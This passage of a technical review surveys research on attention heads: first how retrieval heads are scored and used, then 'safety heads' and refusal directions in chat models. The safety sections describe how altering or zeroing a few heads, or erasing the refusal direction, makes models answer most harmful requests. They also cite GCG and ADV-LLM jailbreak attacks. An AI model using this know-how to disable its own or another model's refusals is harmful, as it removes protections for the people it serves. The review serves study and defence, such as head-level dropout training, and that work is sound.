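| 16 QRHeads | Encyclopaedia questions | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| 16 QRHeads | Chat histories | 85.6% | 83.2% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the score alone produced 9 of the 12.5 points gained over the copying heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it produced about half of a much smaller gain. The lists were also fairly stable. When the selection was repeated on three separate sets of 128 encyclopaedia questions, any two lists of 64 heads had 50 to 57 heads in common.

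A high QRscore doesn't mean that a head can tell the right passage from a similar wrong one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore proposed a score that also penalises attention to distractors. If a head gives the relevant document a total attention of $s^+$ and the distractors $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, its score is

$$\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

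where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the score responds to differences. Suppose one head gives the right document 0.30 and a distractor 0.28, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.01. QRscore prefers the first head. With $\tau = 0.1$, which Tran and colleagues used for Llama, the new score is 0.55 for the first head and 0.71 for the second.

The difference was largest on Quora, a test in which a model has to find duplicates of a question among many that are nearly the same. With Qwen3-4B, the top eight heads by QRscore scored 61.0 out of 100 for ranking the candidates, below the 71.3 for all the model's heads together, while the top eight by the contrastive score reached 81.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, the contrastive heads scored 82.3 and the QRscore heads 74.6.

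Attention from the question can also reveal heads that retrieve from sound and images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, put a six-digit number into a long video, either spoken aloud or shown for one second on a banner, and asked for the number. They scored heads much as QRscore does, but subtracted the attention the same moment received when the question was uninformative. In eight models that accept both sound and video, between 69% and 83% of the top heads for the spoken number were also top heads for the one shown on screen. Ablating the top 5% of heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reduced its accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9%.

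The overlap was lower when the model had to find a natural image instead of a number. Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads a model uses depend more on what it has to find than on whether the evidence is spoken or shown.

### Scoring what a head writes

All these scores measure where a head reads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema et al.) introduces LOCOS, a method that also accounts for what the head writes. It starts from the direct logit contribution $\phi_{t,j}$, the amount that a head adds to the correct token's score at step $t$ by reading from position $j$.

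In the paper's example, a text connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to a question about it is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention, but its output is at right angles to the direction for "Yuki", so it contributes almost nothing to the answer. Another head gives "Eiffel Tower" only 8% of its attention but adds 1.3 points to the score of "Yuki". LOCOS selects this second head, while a score based on attention selects the first.

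By the later layers, the vector at "Eiffel Tower" no longer represents only those words. Other heads may have added information from earlier in the sentence, including the name "Yuki". This would explain how a head can read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", even though nothing in training linked the tower to this particular Yuki. The head that LOCOS selects may therefore perform only the last step of the retrieval.

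Some heads raise the score of the answer wherever they read, for example because the answer is a common word. LOCOS corrects for this by subtracting what the head contributes from the rest of the text, scaled down to the length of the needle. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the model can attend to $N$ positions, the score at one step is

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

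Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. The head adds 4.7 points from the needle and 58.3 from the rest of the text. Scaled to 12 tokens, the second figure is 58.3 × 12/2,988 = 0.23, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Without scaling, the head would appear to get most of its answer from irrelevant text. LOCOS averages this score over the answer tokens in all the trials the model gets right.

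### What happens without these heads

To test the selected heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with its average over other trials. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its query no longer depends on the current text. They scored answers on 800 new NoLiMa trials with ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before any ablation.

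| How the 50 ablated heads were selected | ROUGE-L, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle, minus scaled attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Copying score on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were ablated. Ablating five LOCOS heads lowered it to 0.321, and ablating 50 brought it close to zero in five of the six models tested. The strongest earlier method in this comparison is the copying score on the ordinary needle test, at 0.292.

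The second row of the table is a more demanding control, which applies the same subtraction as LOCOS to attention weights and ignores what the head writes. It accounts for about half of the improvement over 0.292, so much of the benefit comes from comparing the needle with the surrounding text. Gema and colleagues didn't test QRscore, the best-known alternative, so it's unclear how LOCOS compares with it.

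In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only control worked better than LOCOS. Ablating the 20 heads selected by the control left ROUGE-L at 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the 20 selected by LOCOS. This may be because direct contribution doesn't account for what later layers do with a head's output. Gema and colleagues partly corrected for this with a tuned lens, a trained linear map from an intermediate layer to the final prediction. The correction closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but it selected less damaging heads when they ablated only a few. They have no clear explanation for this reversal.

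Another possible objection is that the main result is circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's score, so removing them should lower that score whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as heads that support the answer mostly from outside the needle, and found that this hardly affected the answers.

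That control is weaker than it looks, because a head can also get a negative score by making the answer less likely when it reads the needle. Removing such a head shouldn't hurt performance. The scaling makes this the more likely way to get a strongly negative score. In the 3,000-token example, a head that contributed nothing from the needle would have to add about 750 points to the answer from the rest of the text to score −3, while a head that read the needle would only have to lower the answer by 3 points.

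Tests that were not used to select the heads provide better evidence. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions require facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where questions are about an object's location after a series of movements. Ablating random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 on either test. In the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, however, the copying heads mattered more than the LOCOS heads on MuSiQue.

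The heads also seem to matter little for recall from memory. The ablated models did about as well as the intact ones when asked which country a city is in, who a famous person's mother was, or what two numbers add up to. This shows that the ablation didn't simply break the models. But these prompts are very short, so the results can't rule out general damage to the handling of long texts. The comparison with random heads is some evidence against such damage, although a stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the LOCOS heads. In Qwen3-8B, the top ten LOCOS heads were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36, whereas the random heads came from the whole model.

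Activation patching shared only two or three of its top ten heads with LOCOS. It tests one head at a time, so it can undervalue heads that work as a group. LOCOS, however, assumes that later layers do not change a head's output, which may explain why it ranked several first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B highly. Gema and colleagues advise treating the top LOCOS heads as collectively important, without assuming that each one is important.

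### From one language to another

A user may ask a question in German about a document in English. A head that attends to "dog" in the document when the model writes "Hund" has retrieved the right information, but this does not raise its copying score.

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* describes a needle test in which the text is in English and the question and answer are in another language. A second language model matches each word of the answer to its counterpart in the needle. A head gets credit if it attends most to that counterpart as the tested model writes the word. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads.

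In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 transition heads for German were also among the top 15 heads for copying German text. The overlap was also 2 for Swahili and English (with a Chinese text for English), 6 for Chinese and 0 for Afrikaans. It was much larger among the top 100 heads, at between 57 and 71. The top transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, and many of the top copying heads were in the last few.

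The researchers then masked 25 heads at a time and gave the models maths problems with the question and answer in the same language. With no heads masked, Llama-3.1-8B solved an average of 60.7% of the problems across four languages. It solved 52.0% with 25 random heads masked, 38.9% with the copying heads masked, and only 6.7% with the transition heads masked. The difference between the two kinds was smaller when 50 heads were masked, with the model solving 13.1% without the copying heads and 2.5% without the transition heads.

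Masking the 25 transition heads reduced accuracy on English problems from 73.2% to 3.6%, even though these problems require no translation. This suggests that the heads do more than carry information between languages. The researchers suggest that the model reasons in a form independent of the output language, and that transition heads help turn the result into words, even in English. A simpler possible explanation is that the model needs these heads to write coherently at all. When the researchers examined German exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong under both kinds of masking, 64% of the answers were incoherent with the transition heads masked, compared with 13% with the copying heads masked.

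Two technical details add to the uncertainty. The model that matched the words agreed with a human annotator on only 67% of its matches. It often linked the answering model's own comments back to the needle, which could give credit to heads that weren't translating anything. The masking may also fail to remove a head's output. The paper's formula sets all of a head's raw attention scores to the same large negative number, but softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. If the code follows the formula, a masked head writes an average of the whole text into the residual stream, which might itself disrupt the model's writing.

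### Using retrieval heads to improve a model

If these heads really help a model use long texts, strengthening them or making better use of their attention should improve its answers. Ma and Okazaki took the first route with the training method described earlier, which they call RetMask. It teaches a model to prefer the answers it gives with its copying heads intact to those it gives with them masked, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $r$ be the amount by which training has shifted the log odds in favour of the intact model's answer. DPO minimizes

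$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(\beta r)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Unlike the method Wang and Veitch used for truthful heads, DPO sets no target for $r$, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart, but with less and less force.

The training examples were short, averaging 64 tokens in the request and 495 in the answer, but Llama-3.1-8B still improved on texts of 128,000 tokens. The largest relative gains were in writing answers with citations (3.1 to 5.3) and ranking passages by relevance (13.7 to 18.2), both of which require more than copying. The copying scores of the masked heads rose by an average of 0.051, while those of the other heads barely changed.

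Only part of RetMask's gain depends on retrieval heads. When Ma and Okazaki took the rejected answers from a smaller model instead, the average score rose by 1.1 points, about half of RetMask's 2.3. On Qwen3-8B, RetMask raised the score by only 0.9 points, and masking random heads worked slightly better. RetMask also helped Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, although the model's score on texts of 64,000 tokens rose only from 25.0 to 25.6.

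Wang and colleagues directly trained the attention of retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, rewarding the model when these heads attended more to a relevant page than to the other pages of a document. The share of questions for which the model ranked a relevant page first rose by 6 percentage points.

A second approach changes how the model generates text without changing its weights. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with a puzzle in which the model has to follow a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, its QRHeads could still locate the correct connection, ranking it among the top 5%, but the attention they gave it had fallen sharply.

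DYSCO strengthens this signal each time the model writes a token. It first runs the model only as far as the middle layers and averages the attention of the QRHeads. It combines the result with the averages from earlier steps and selects the tokens that account for most of the attention. Then it runs the whole model, adding $\log \beta$ to the raw attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, with $\beta > 1$. This multiplies their weights by $\beta$ before softmax rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If a head gives the selected tokens 10% of its attention and $\beta$ is 2, their share rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

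On texts of 128,000 tokens, DYSCO improved Qwen3-8B by 3.5 points on MRCR, where the model must find one conversation among many similar ones, and by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of reasoning tasks with realistic documents. Ye and colleagues also tried DYSCO with random heads in place of the QRHeads, and with a selection of tokens that stayed fixed as the model wrote.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | DYSCO | With random heads | With fixed tokens |
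|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | 43.4 | 51.2 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Following a path, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 33 | 20 | 23 |
| Multiple-choice questions, 128,000 tokens | 61 | 66 | 63 | 64 |

The choice of heads matters most in the path puzzle, where random heads gave almost no improvement. On LongBench v2, random heads gave nearly half the improvement that the selected heads did. Generating 8,000 tokens from a text of 128,000 takes only about 4–6% more computation with DYSCO, because most of the computation goes into reading the text. Each new token takes about 60% more computation, so the output appears more slowly. On the path puzzle with texts of 32,000 tokens, DYSCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 1% to 2%.

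### Why the scores select different heads

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the scores pick out heads that perform different steps of the same process. According to Ye and colleagues, the QRHeads of Qwen3-8B are in layers 17 to 20. The top ten LOCOS heads in the same model are in layers 29 to 34, so the two lists don't overlap. The earlier heads may match the question to the relevant passage, and the later ones may turn what the model has found into an answer. The layers don't prove this, because measuring direct contribution favours heads near the output, and nobody has yet traced information from one group to the other in this model.

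Another part of the explanation is that heads are redundant, so two scores can select different heads that find much the same evidence. *Re³Rank* (2026) uses the attention of two heads in Qwen3-4B to rank passages. The better of the two placed 55% of the relevant passages in its top three. Other heads found only 8–9% of the passages it missed, whereas an equally accurate head with independent errors would have found about 55%.

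Lists that share most of their heads can also perform differently, so a large overlap is weak evidence that two lists will work equally well. Ma and colleagues selected 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for HeadMem, their method of searching long texts, and then made three more lists of 16. Each new list shared 11 heads with the original. Two of them beat the keyword search BM25 on texts of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The third, selected without any question-answering examples, scored only 27.2 and 19.0 out of 100 at those lengths. It lacked two layer 2 heads from the original list, though this may not fully explain its low scores.

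"Retrieval head" is thus best understood relative to the score and examples used to identify such heads. The ablations show that many of these heads matter, but no single list contains all the heads a model needs to use information from its prompt. This matters to developers who save memory by storing full keys and values only for retrieval heads. If they choose those heads by copying scores alone, they may discard information the model needs to paraphrase or to answer in another language. Gema and colleagues recommend combining several scores before deciding what to discard.

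## Heads on which refusal of harmful requests appears to depend

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and most refusals open with one of a few phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Some heads must contribute to refusal, because only attention can carry information about the request to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply. It is still unclear whether refusal depends on a few particular heads.

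Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, concluded that refusal of harmful requests depends on some attention heads. They looked for safety heads, whose removal or alteration changes how often a model refuses. Altering just one made Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat respond to most of the harmful requests in their tests. But the result depended heavily on how they altered the head, and later studies have ranked different heads highest.

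### Scoring a head by how the reply shifts

Zhou and colleagues studied Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two chat models trained from the same base model, which may be why many of their top-ranked heads coincide. The researchers altered heads in two ways. The first makes attention even, so that position $t$ gives each of the $t$ tokens so far the same weight, $1/t$. The head's output is not scaled down, but the head no longer favors some tokens over others. The second leaves the head's attention unchanged and scales its output down to almost nothing, which is nearly the same as zeroing it.

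To score head $h$ on a harmful request $q$, they compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the alteration, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{score}(q,h) = \sum_v p(v \mid q)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid q)}{p_h(v \mid q)}$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution over tokens $v$, and $p_h$ is the distribution with the head altered. The score is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that because refusals are so uniform, any change from the usual distribution suggests a shift towards answering.

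That inference isn't always safe, because the divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. In this invented example, altering either head reduces the probability of a refusal by the same amount.

| | Opening of a refusal | Opening of an answer | Anything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Head A altered | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
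| Head B altered | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Altering a head may make the model incoherent rather than more willing to answer, so the score needs to be checked against complete replies. Zhou and colleagues did this with three sets of harmful requests. For each request, they altered the highest-scoring head, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. Making the head's attention even raised the average share of requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered from 4% to 64%. Vicuna's share rose from 27% to 55%.

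These percentages depend on a crude test. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, which included "illegal" and "I cannot" but also "However" and "In fact". Zhou and colleagues also counted very short or repetitive replies as harmless. The test could miss some harmful answers, and it could count a rambling reply with nothing useful in it as harmful.

The main experiments used no system prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation, because these add their own protection. With Llama-2's official template and system prompt, the unaltered model answered none of the harmful requests. Spreading a safety head's attention evenly raised that share above 30%, a large effect but well below the 64% reached without the system prompt.

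### From single requests to a whole dataset

The head with the highest score can differ from one request to the next. To find heads that matter for harmful requests in general, Zhou and colleagues measured changes in the model's internal representations. They took the top-layer activations for every harmful request in a dataset and stacked them into a matrix with one row per request. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into its strongest patterns, gave them a set of vectors $U$ for the original model. Repeating this with head $h$ altered gave a second set, $U_h$. The head's score is the sum of the angles between the spaces that the two sets span:

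$$\phi(h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \arccos \sigma_r\!\left(U^{\top} U_h\right)$$

where $R$ is the number of patterns compared and $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value, which equals the cosine of the $r$-th angle. If $R$ is 2 and the cosines are 1 and 0.5, one pattern is unchanged and the other has turned by 60°, so the head scores 60°. Like the divergence, this measures how much changes and not in which direction. It also uses only harmful requests, so a head that affects how the model represents any text could score highly.

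The last step was a greedy search for groups of heads. The search starts with the highest-scoring head, tests it with each of the others, and keeps the pair with the highest combined score. It adds more heads in the same way, up to a total of about five. Choosing five of 1,024 heads takes roughly 5,000 evaluations. None of them requires the model to write a reply, so the search took 6 hours on one graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues estimated that methods based on complete replies would take about 850 hours. A greedy search can miss two heads that matter only in combination, because it never tests them together unless it has already chosen one of them.

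When three heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, or 0.018% of its parameters, were made to spread their attention evenly across tokens, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose to 72%. Changing larger groups of heads had less effect because the model began to produce nonsense.

Zhou and colleagues also made each of the 1,024 heads spread its attention evenly, one head at a time, and measured the replies directly. Most of these changes had a negligible effect, and the few heads that mattered were the same on two sets of requests. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few heads, because the test doesn't rely on either score and compares the safety heads with every other head instead of a random sample.

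Making attention uniform in the safety heads did little harm to the model's ordinary abilities, as measured by five sets of short questions on reading, common sense and school science. Scores were usually higher than after two standard methods for pruning a model's weights. The change therefore didn't simply break the model, although short questions are a poor test of whether it can still write a long, coherent answer.

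### Even attention and shrunken outputs

Zhou and colleagues found that removing a safety head's output damaged refusal far less than making the head attend to everything equally. If the head is needed for refusal, one would expect removing its output to do at least as much damage. The table shows the increase in the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over groups of one to five heads. An increase from 10% to 60% would appear as +0.50.

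| Model and requests | Even attention, heads chosen per dataset | Shrunken output, heads chosen per dataset | Even attention, heads chosen per request | Shrunken output, heads chosen per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| Llama-2, JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Vicuna, Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
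| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 | +0.33 | +0.10 |

For Llama-2, the two alterations also produced top-ten lists of heads with very little overlap. The list based on shrunken outputs varied more across datasets.

Zhou and colleagues think safety heads extract the signs of harm from a request, which a head can't do if it attends evenly to everything. They suggest that shrinking a head's output has less effect than making its attention even because models are redundant, so the head's influence may persist after its removal.

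This explanation is incomplete, because a head with no output also fails to pass on signs of harm. If other heads can compensate for that, they should also be able to compensate for a head that attends to the wrong words, unless that head's output itself interferes with refusal.

Research on inactive heads suggests how that could happen. According to *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), heads are often dormant: they attend mainly to an attention sink at the first token and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

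In an invented example, the first of ten tokens has a value of 0.02 and the other nine have a value of 2. A dormant head gives the first token 96% of its attention and spreads the rest evenly, so it writes 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 2 ≈ 0.1. Shrinking its output to zero removes only that 0.1. Making the head attend evenly to all ten tokens raises its output to 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 2 ≈ 1.8, a change about 17 times as large, so this intervention activates a head that was contributing almost nothing.

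If the safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat are mostly dormant, that would explain both the difference in effect and the difference between the lists. Nobody appears to have tested whether they are. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on the base model, Llama-2-7B, in which zeroing a dormant head left the model's prediction error unchanged. Whether a head was dormant depended on the text, so a head could be dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code. A safety head could also be dormant on most text and active on harmful requests, in which case Zhou and colleagues' explanation might still be right.

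Spreading these heads' attention evenly has only a small effect on ordinary tasks, which is some evidence that it does more than add noise, since noise should harm other abilities too. But the search selected the heads whose alteration most changed the representation of harmful requests, so it may have found the few heads where noise happens to interfere with refusal.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of heads. When Zhou and colleagues chose three heads separately for each request, the two alterations had almost the same effect on Llama-2, at +0.33 and +0.32 on Malicious Instruct and +0.39 and +0.41 on JailbreakBench. Removing a head's output can therefore greatly reduce refusals if the heads suit the request. The near-zero results come only from heads chosen for a whole dataset, and the method that scores heads this way may select poorly when it relies on shrunken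 outputs. Applying both alterations to the same heads would separate the effect of the alteration from that of the selection.

### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

A different way to find safety heads starts from the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the difference of means between a chat model's activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones:

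$$r = \bar x_{\text{harmful}} - \bar x_{\text{harmless}}$$

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The candidates were the differences between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, computed at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction. The refusal direction was the candidate with the most effect on refusal and the least on other behaviour. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they refused far fewer when the direction was erased from their activations. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

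Later work has found more than one direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had similar effects. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), other researchers have found families of directions that control refusal, and a separate direction for whether a request is harmful.

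Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, used the refusal direction to rank heads. If $o_h$ is what head $h$ writes at the last token of the prompt, its score is

$$s_h = \frac{|\,o_h \cdot r\,|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

which is the length of the part of the output that lies along $r$. They ranked the heads separately for each of 50 harmful prompts, zeroed the top heads, and had another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judge whether the reply was harmful. They did this in two Llama and two Qwen models.

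Zeroing a moderate number of heads made harmful replies much more common. With 50 heads removed, about 5% of its heads, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote a fluent answer to a request it had previously refused. After about 200 were removed, its replies became very short or incoherent. Qwen-7B-Chat began to fail earlier, often replying that it was sorry but not sure what the user meant. Such replies made up 4% of its replies with 100 heads removed and 46% with 200. Huang and colleagues attribute them to confusion and don't count them as a recovery of safety.

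The main experiments don't compare these heads with random ones, so some of the effect could come from removing any 50 heads. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a head that writes 3 units towards refusal gets the same score as one that writes 3 units against it, although removing the second should make the model more likely to refuse.

Huang and colleagues found their safety heads mostly in the middle and upper layers, and they note that Zhou and colleagues' heads were mainly in early ones. Both findings could be right, because an early head might detect a sign of harm and write it in a form that later components convert into the refusal direction. Altering that head would affect refusal, but its output could be at right angles to $r$ and so score zero. The location may also vary between models, since *ASGuard* (2025) describes a re-run of Zhou and colleagues' search that found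 safety heads in both early and late layers.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) applies a similar ranking to the heads of three fine-tuned models, scoring each head on refusal of harmful requests and on refusal of questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Most heads scored close to zero on both, and those that scored highly on one tended to score highly on the other. At least some "safety heads" may therefore help a model refuse in general.

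The refusal direction also allows a test of Zhou and colleagues' claim that safety heads matter because of where they attend. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models towards or away from refusal while holding every attention weight at its unsteered value. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%. The steering worked mainly by changing the heads' outputs and had almost no influence on where they attended. This suggests that once a model has a refusal signal, later heads can act on it without changing where they attend. It doesn't refute Zhou and colleagues, because Cheng and colleagues added the refusal vector around the middle of each network, after earlier heads had already processed the request.

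### Spreading refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, a fault in those heads could disable it. Huang and colleagues propose attention head-level dropout, a training method that aims to make the model less dependent on any of them. It switches off heads at random during training, so the model has to learn to refuse with whichever heads remain. If each head were switched off half the time, a refusal that needed three particular heads would have all three in only one training pass in eight.

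The training data were 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, each paired with the model's own original reply. Huang and colleagues minimized

$$0.2\,L_{\text{harmful}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{harmless}}$$

where $L$ is the average negative log probability of the recorded replies. For the harmful instructions, every head had a 50% chance of being switched off, and the outputs of the remaining heads were doubled to keep the total at about its normal size. For the harmless instructions, all heads stayed on, which was meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

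After this training, the share of harmful replies rose much more slowly as the researchers removed the top-ranked heads. The table shows two of their tests for side effects. The last column is the share of requests refused in a set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals.

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1% → 81.1% |
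| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5% → 13.3% |

The losses were small, and the models didn't become safer just by refusing more requests of every kind. Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the losses came from the method or from the limited set of harmless examples.

It is less clear that refusal now depends on more heads in general, because the models were both trained and tested on refusing with heads missing. They might do no better than the original models if a head were instead made to attend evenly to everything, the alteration that had the largest effect in Zhou and colleagues' work. Huang and colleagues also compare the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the same examples without dropout, so some of the improvement could come from the extra refusal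 training. Because developers don't publish their safety training data, Huang and colleagues started from finished chat models, so the effect of using dropout from the start of safety training is unknown.

### Why the ablation results conflict

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (May 2026) reported that zeroing up to 20 top-ranked heads changed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals they tested in each of three models. However, they had ranked the heads by attention to the system prompt, not by effect on refusal.

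This conflicts less with the earlier work than it appears to. Zhou and colleagues also found almost no effect when they shrank the outputs of up to five heads chosen for a whole dataset, and their large effects came mostly from making heads attend evenly. The contrast with Huang and colleagues is sharper, because both studies zeroed heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But Huang and colleagues removed more heads, chose them by what they write along the refusal direction, and made a new list for every prompt. Any of these differences could explain why refusals disappeared in their study but not in the other.

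Newer models may also rely less on a handful of heads than Llama-2-7b-chat did. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an on-off switch for each component of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the smallest set whose removal stops the model refusing. When they limited the search to whole heads, it selected 8.89% of them, or about 91. Removing these heads raised the rate of harmful replies from 0.8% to 60.2% and lowered the model's MMLU score by about 10 points, so they also had other functions. When they searched over individual neurons instead, removing 0.32% of them raised the rate to 96.1% and lowered the MMLU score by 5.5 points. They count any single output of a weight matrix as a neuron, which can include units inside attention blocks. The comparison therefore shows that whole heads are a poor unit for isolating refusal in this model, but not that attention is unimportant. A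 developer who protected or monitored only three heads, based on the Llama-2 results, would probably miss much of what this newer model uses to refuse.

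## Heads that detect harm, trigger refusal or suppress it

To refuse a request for a phishing email, a chatbot's model has to detect that the request is harmful and turn the reply towards a refusal. A head that does either job could count as a safety head, and so could one that suppresses refusal, because altering any of them changes how often the model refuses. Zhou and colleagues scored heads by how much the model changed when they altered each one, which doesn't separate these functions. The difference matters to developers because strengthening the heads that detect harm won't help much if the model already detects it and answers anyway.

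### Telling detection from refusal

*How to Make LLMs Safer?* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2025) distinguishes detection heads, which respond strongly to harmful prompts, from refusal heads, which push the model towards refusing. Scaling up the output of both raised Llama-3's share of safe replies from 77% to 99% under GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Under ADV-LLM, in which a language model learns to write the attacks, the share rose from 15% to 99%.

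The same researchers extended the method to six models in *From Detection to Refusal* (2026). They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible, such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same sentence with "model" in place of "bomb". The detection score of head $h$ is

$$D_h = \operatorname{mean}\left(A^{\text{harmful}}_{T,j} - A^{\text{neutral}}_{T,j}\right)$$

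where $T$ is the last token of the prompt and $j$ is the position of the word that differs. If a head gives "bomb" 30% of its attention and "model" 5%, it scores 0.25 on that pair. A head that gives 40% to either word scores zero, because it attends to the object of the sentence whatever it is. The top heads were mostly in the early and middle layers.

To find refusal heads, Chu and colleagues let the model reply to both prompts and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each reply. The average for replies to harmful prompts minus the average for replies to neutral ones gives a refusal direction $d$ for each layer. If $\bar o_h$ is what head $h$ writes on average during a reply, its score is

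$$c_h = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\left(\bar o_h \cdot d\right)$$

Unlike Huang and colleagues' score, this one keeps its sign, so a head that writes against refusal scores below zero. But it measures heads while the model is already writing "I can't provide information on…", so a head that only helps finish that sentence could score as well as one that started it. It also uses only harmful prompts, so a head that writes along $d$ on every prompt will score highly. This seems to have happened to some extent in Llama-2, where the refusal heads contributed 0.235 to the refusal direction on harmful prompts and 0.148 on neutral ones. The separation was much better in Qwen3, at 0.976 and 0.259.

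The detection heads were more selective. In Qwen3, they contributed 0.276 on harmful prompts and 0.082 on harmless prompts written to look harmful. They contributed only 0.019 on school maths problems, so they don't simply respond to difficult input.

Chu and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the detection heads influence the refusal heads. When they replaced the detection heads' outputs in the harmful run with those from the neutral run, the difference between the refusal heads' outputs in the two runs shrank by 20–35% in five of the six models. Patching the harmful run's outputs into the neutral run produced 39–71% of the difference. The effect may be larger in this direction because the model has several routes from harm to refusal, so blocking one has less effect than activating one. In the sixth model, Llama-3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%, so most of the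 signal must reach the refusal heads by another route. The experiment did not measure whether patching changed how often the models refused.

Some of the other routes probably go through MLPs. Chu and colleagues identified "safety neurons" in the MLPs that write along the refusal direction, and zeroing these neurons reduced the refusal heads' contribution more than zeroing the detection heads did. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also reports a large role for MLPs. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, a probe could recognise harmful requests throughout the model's written reasoning, but the MLPs wrote strongly towards refusal only when the answer began.

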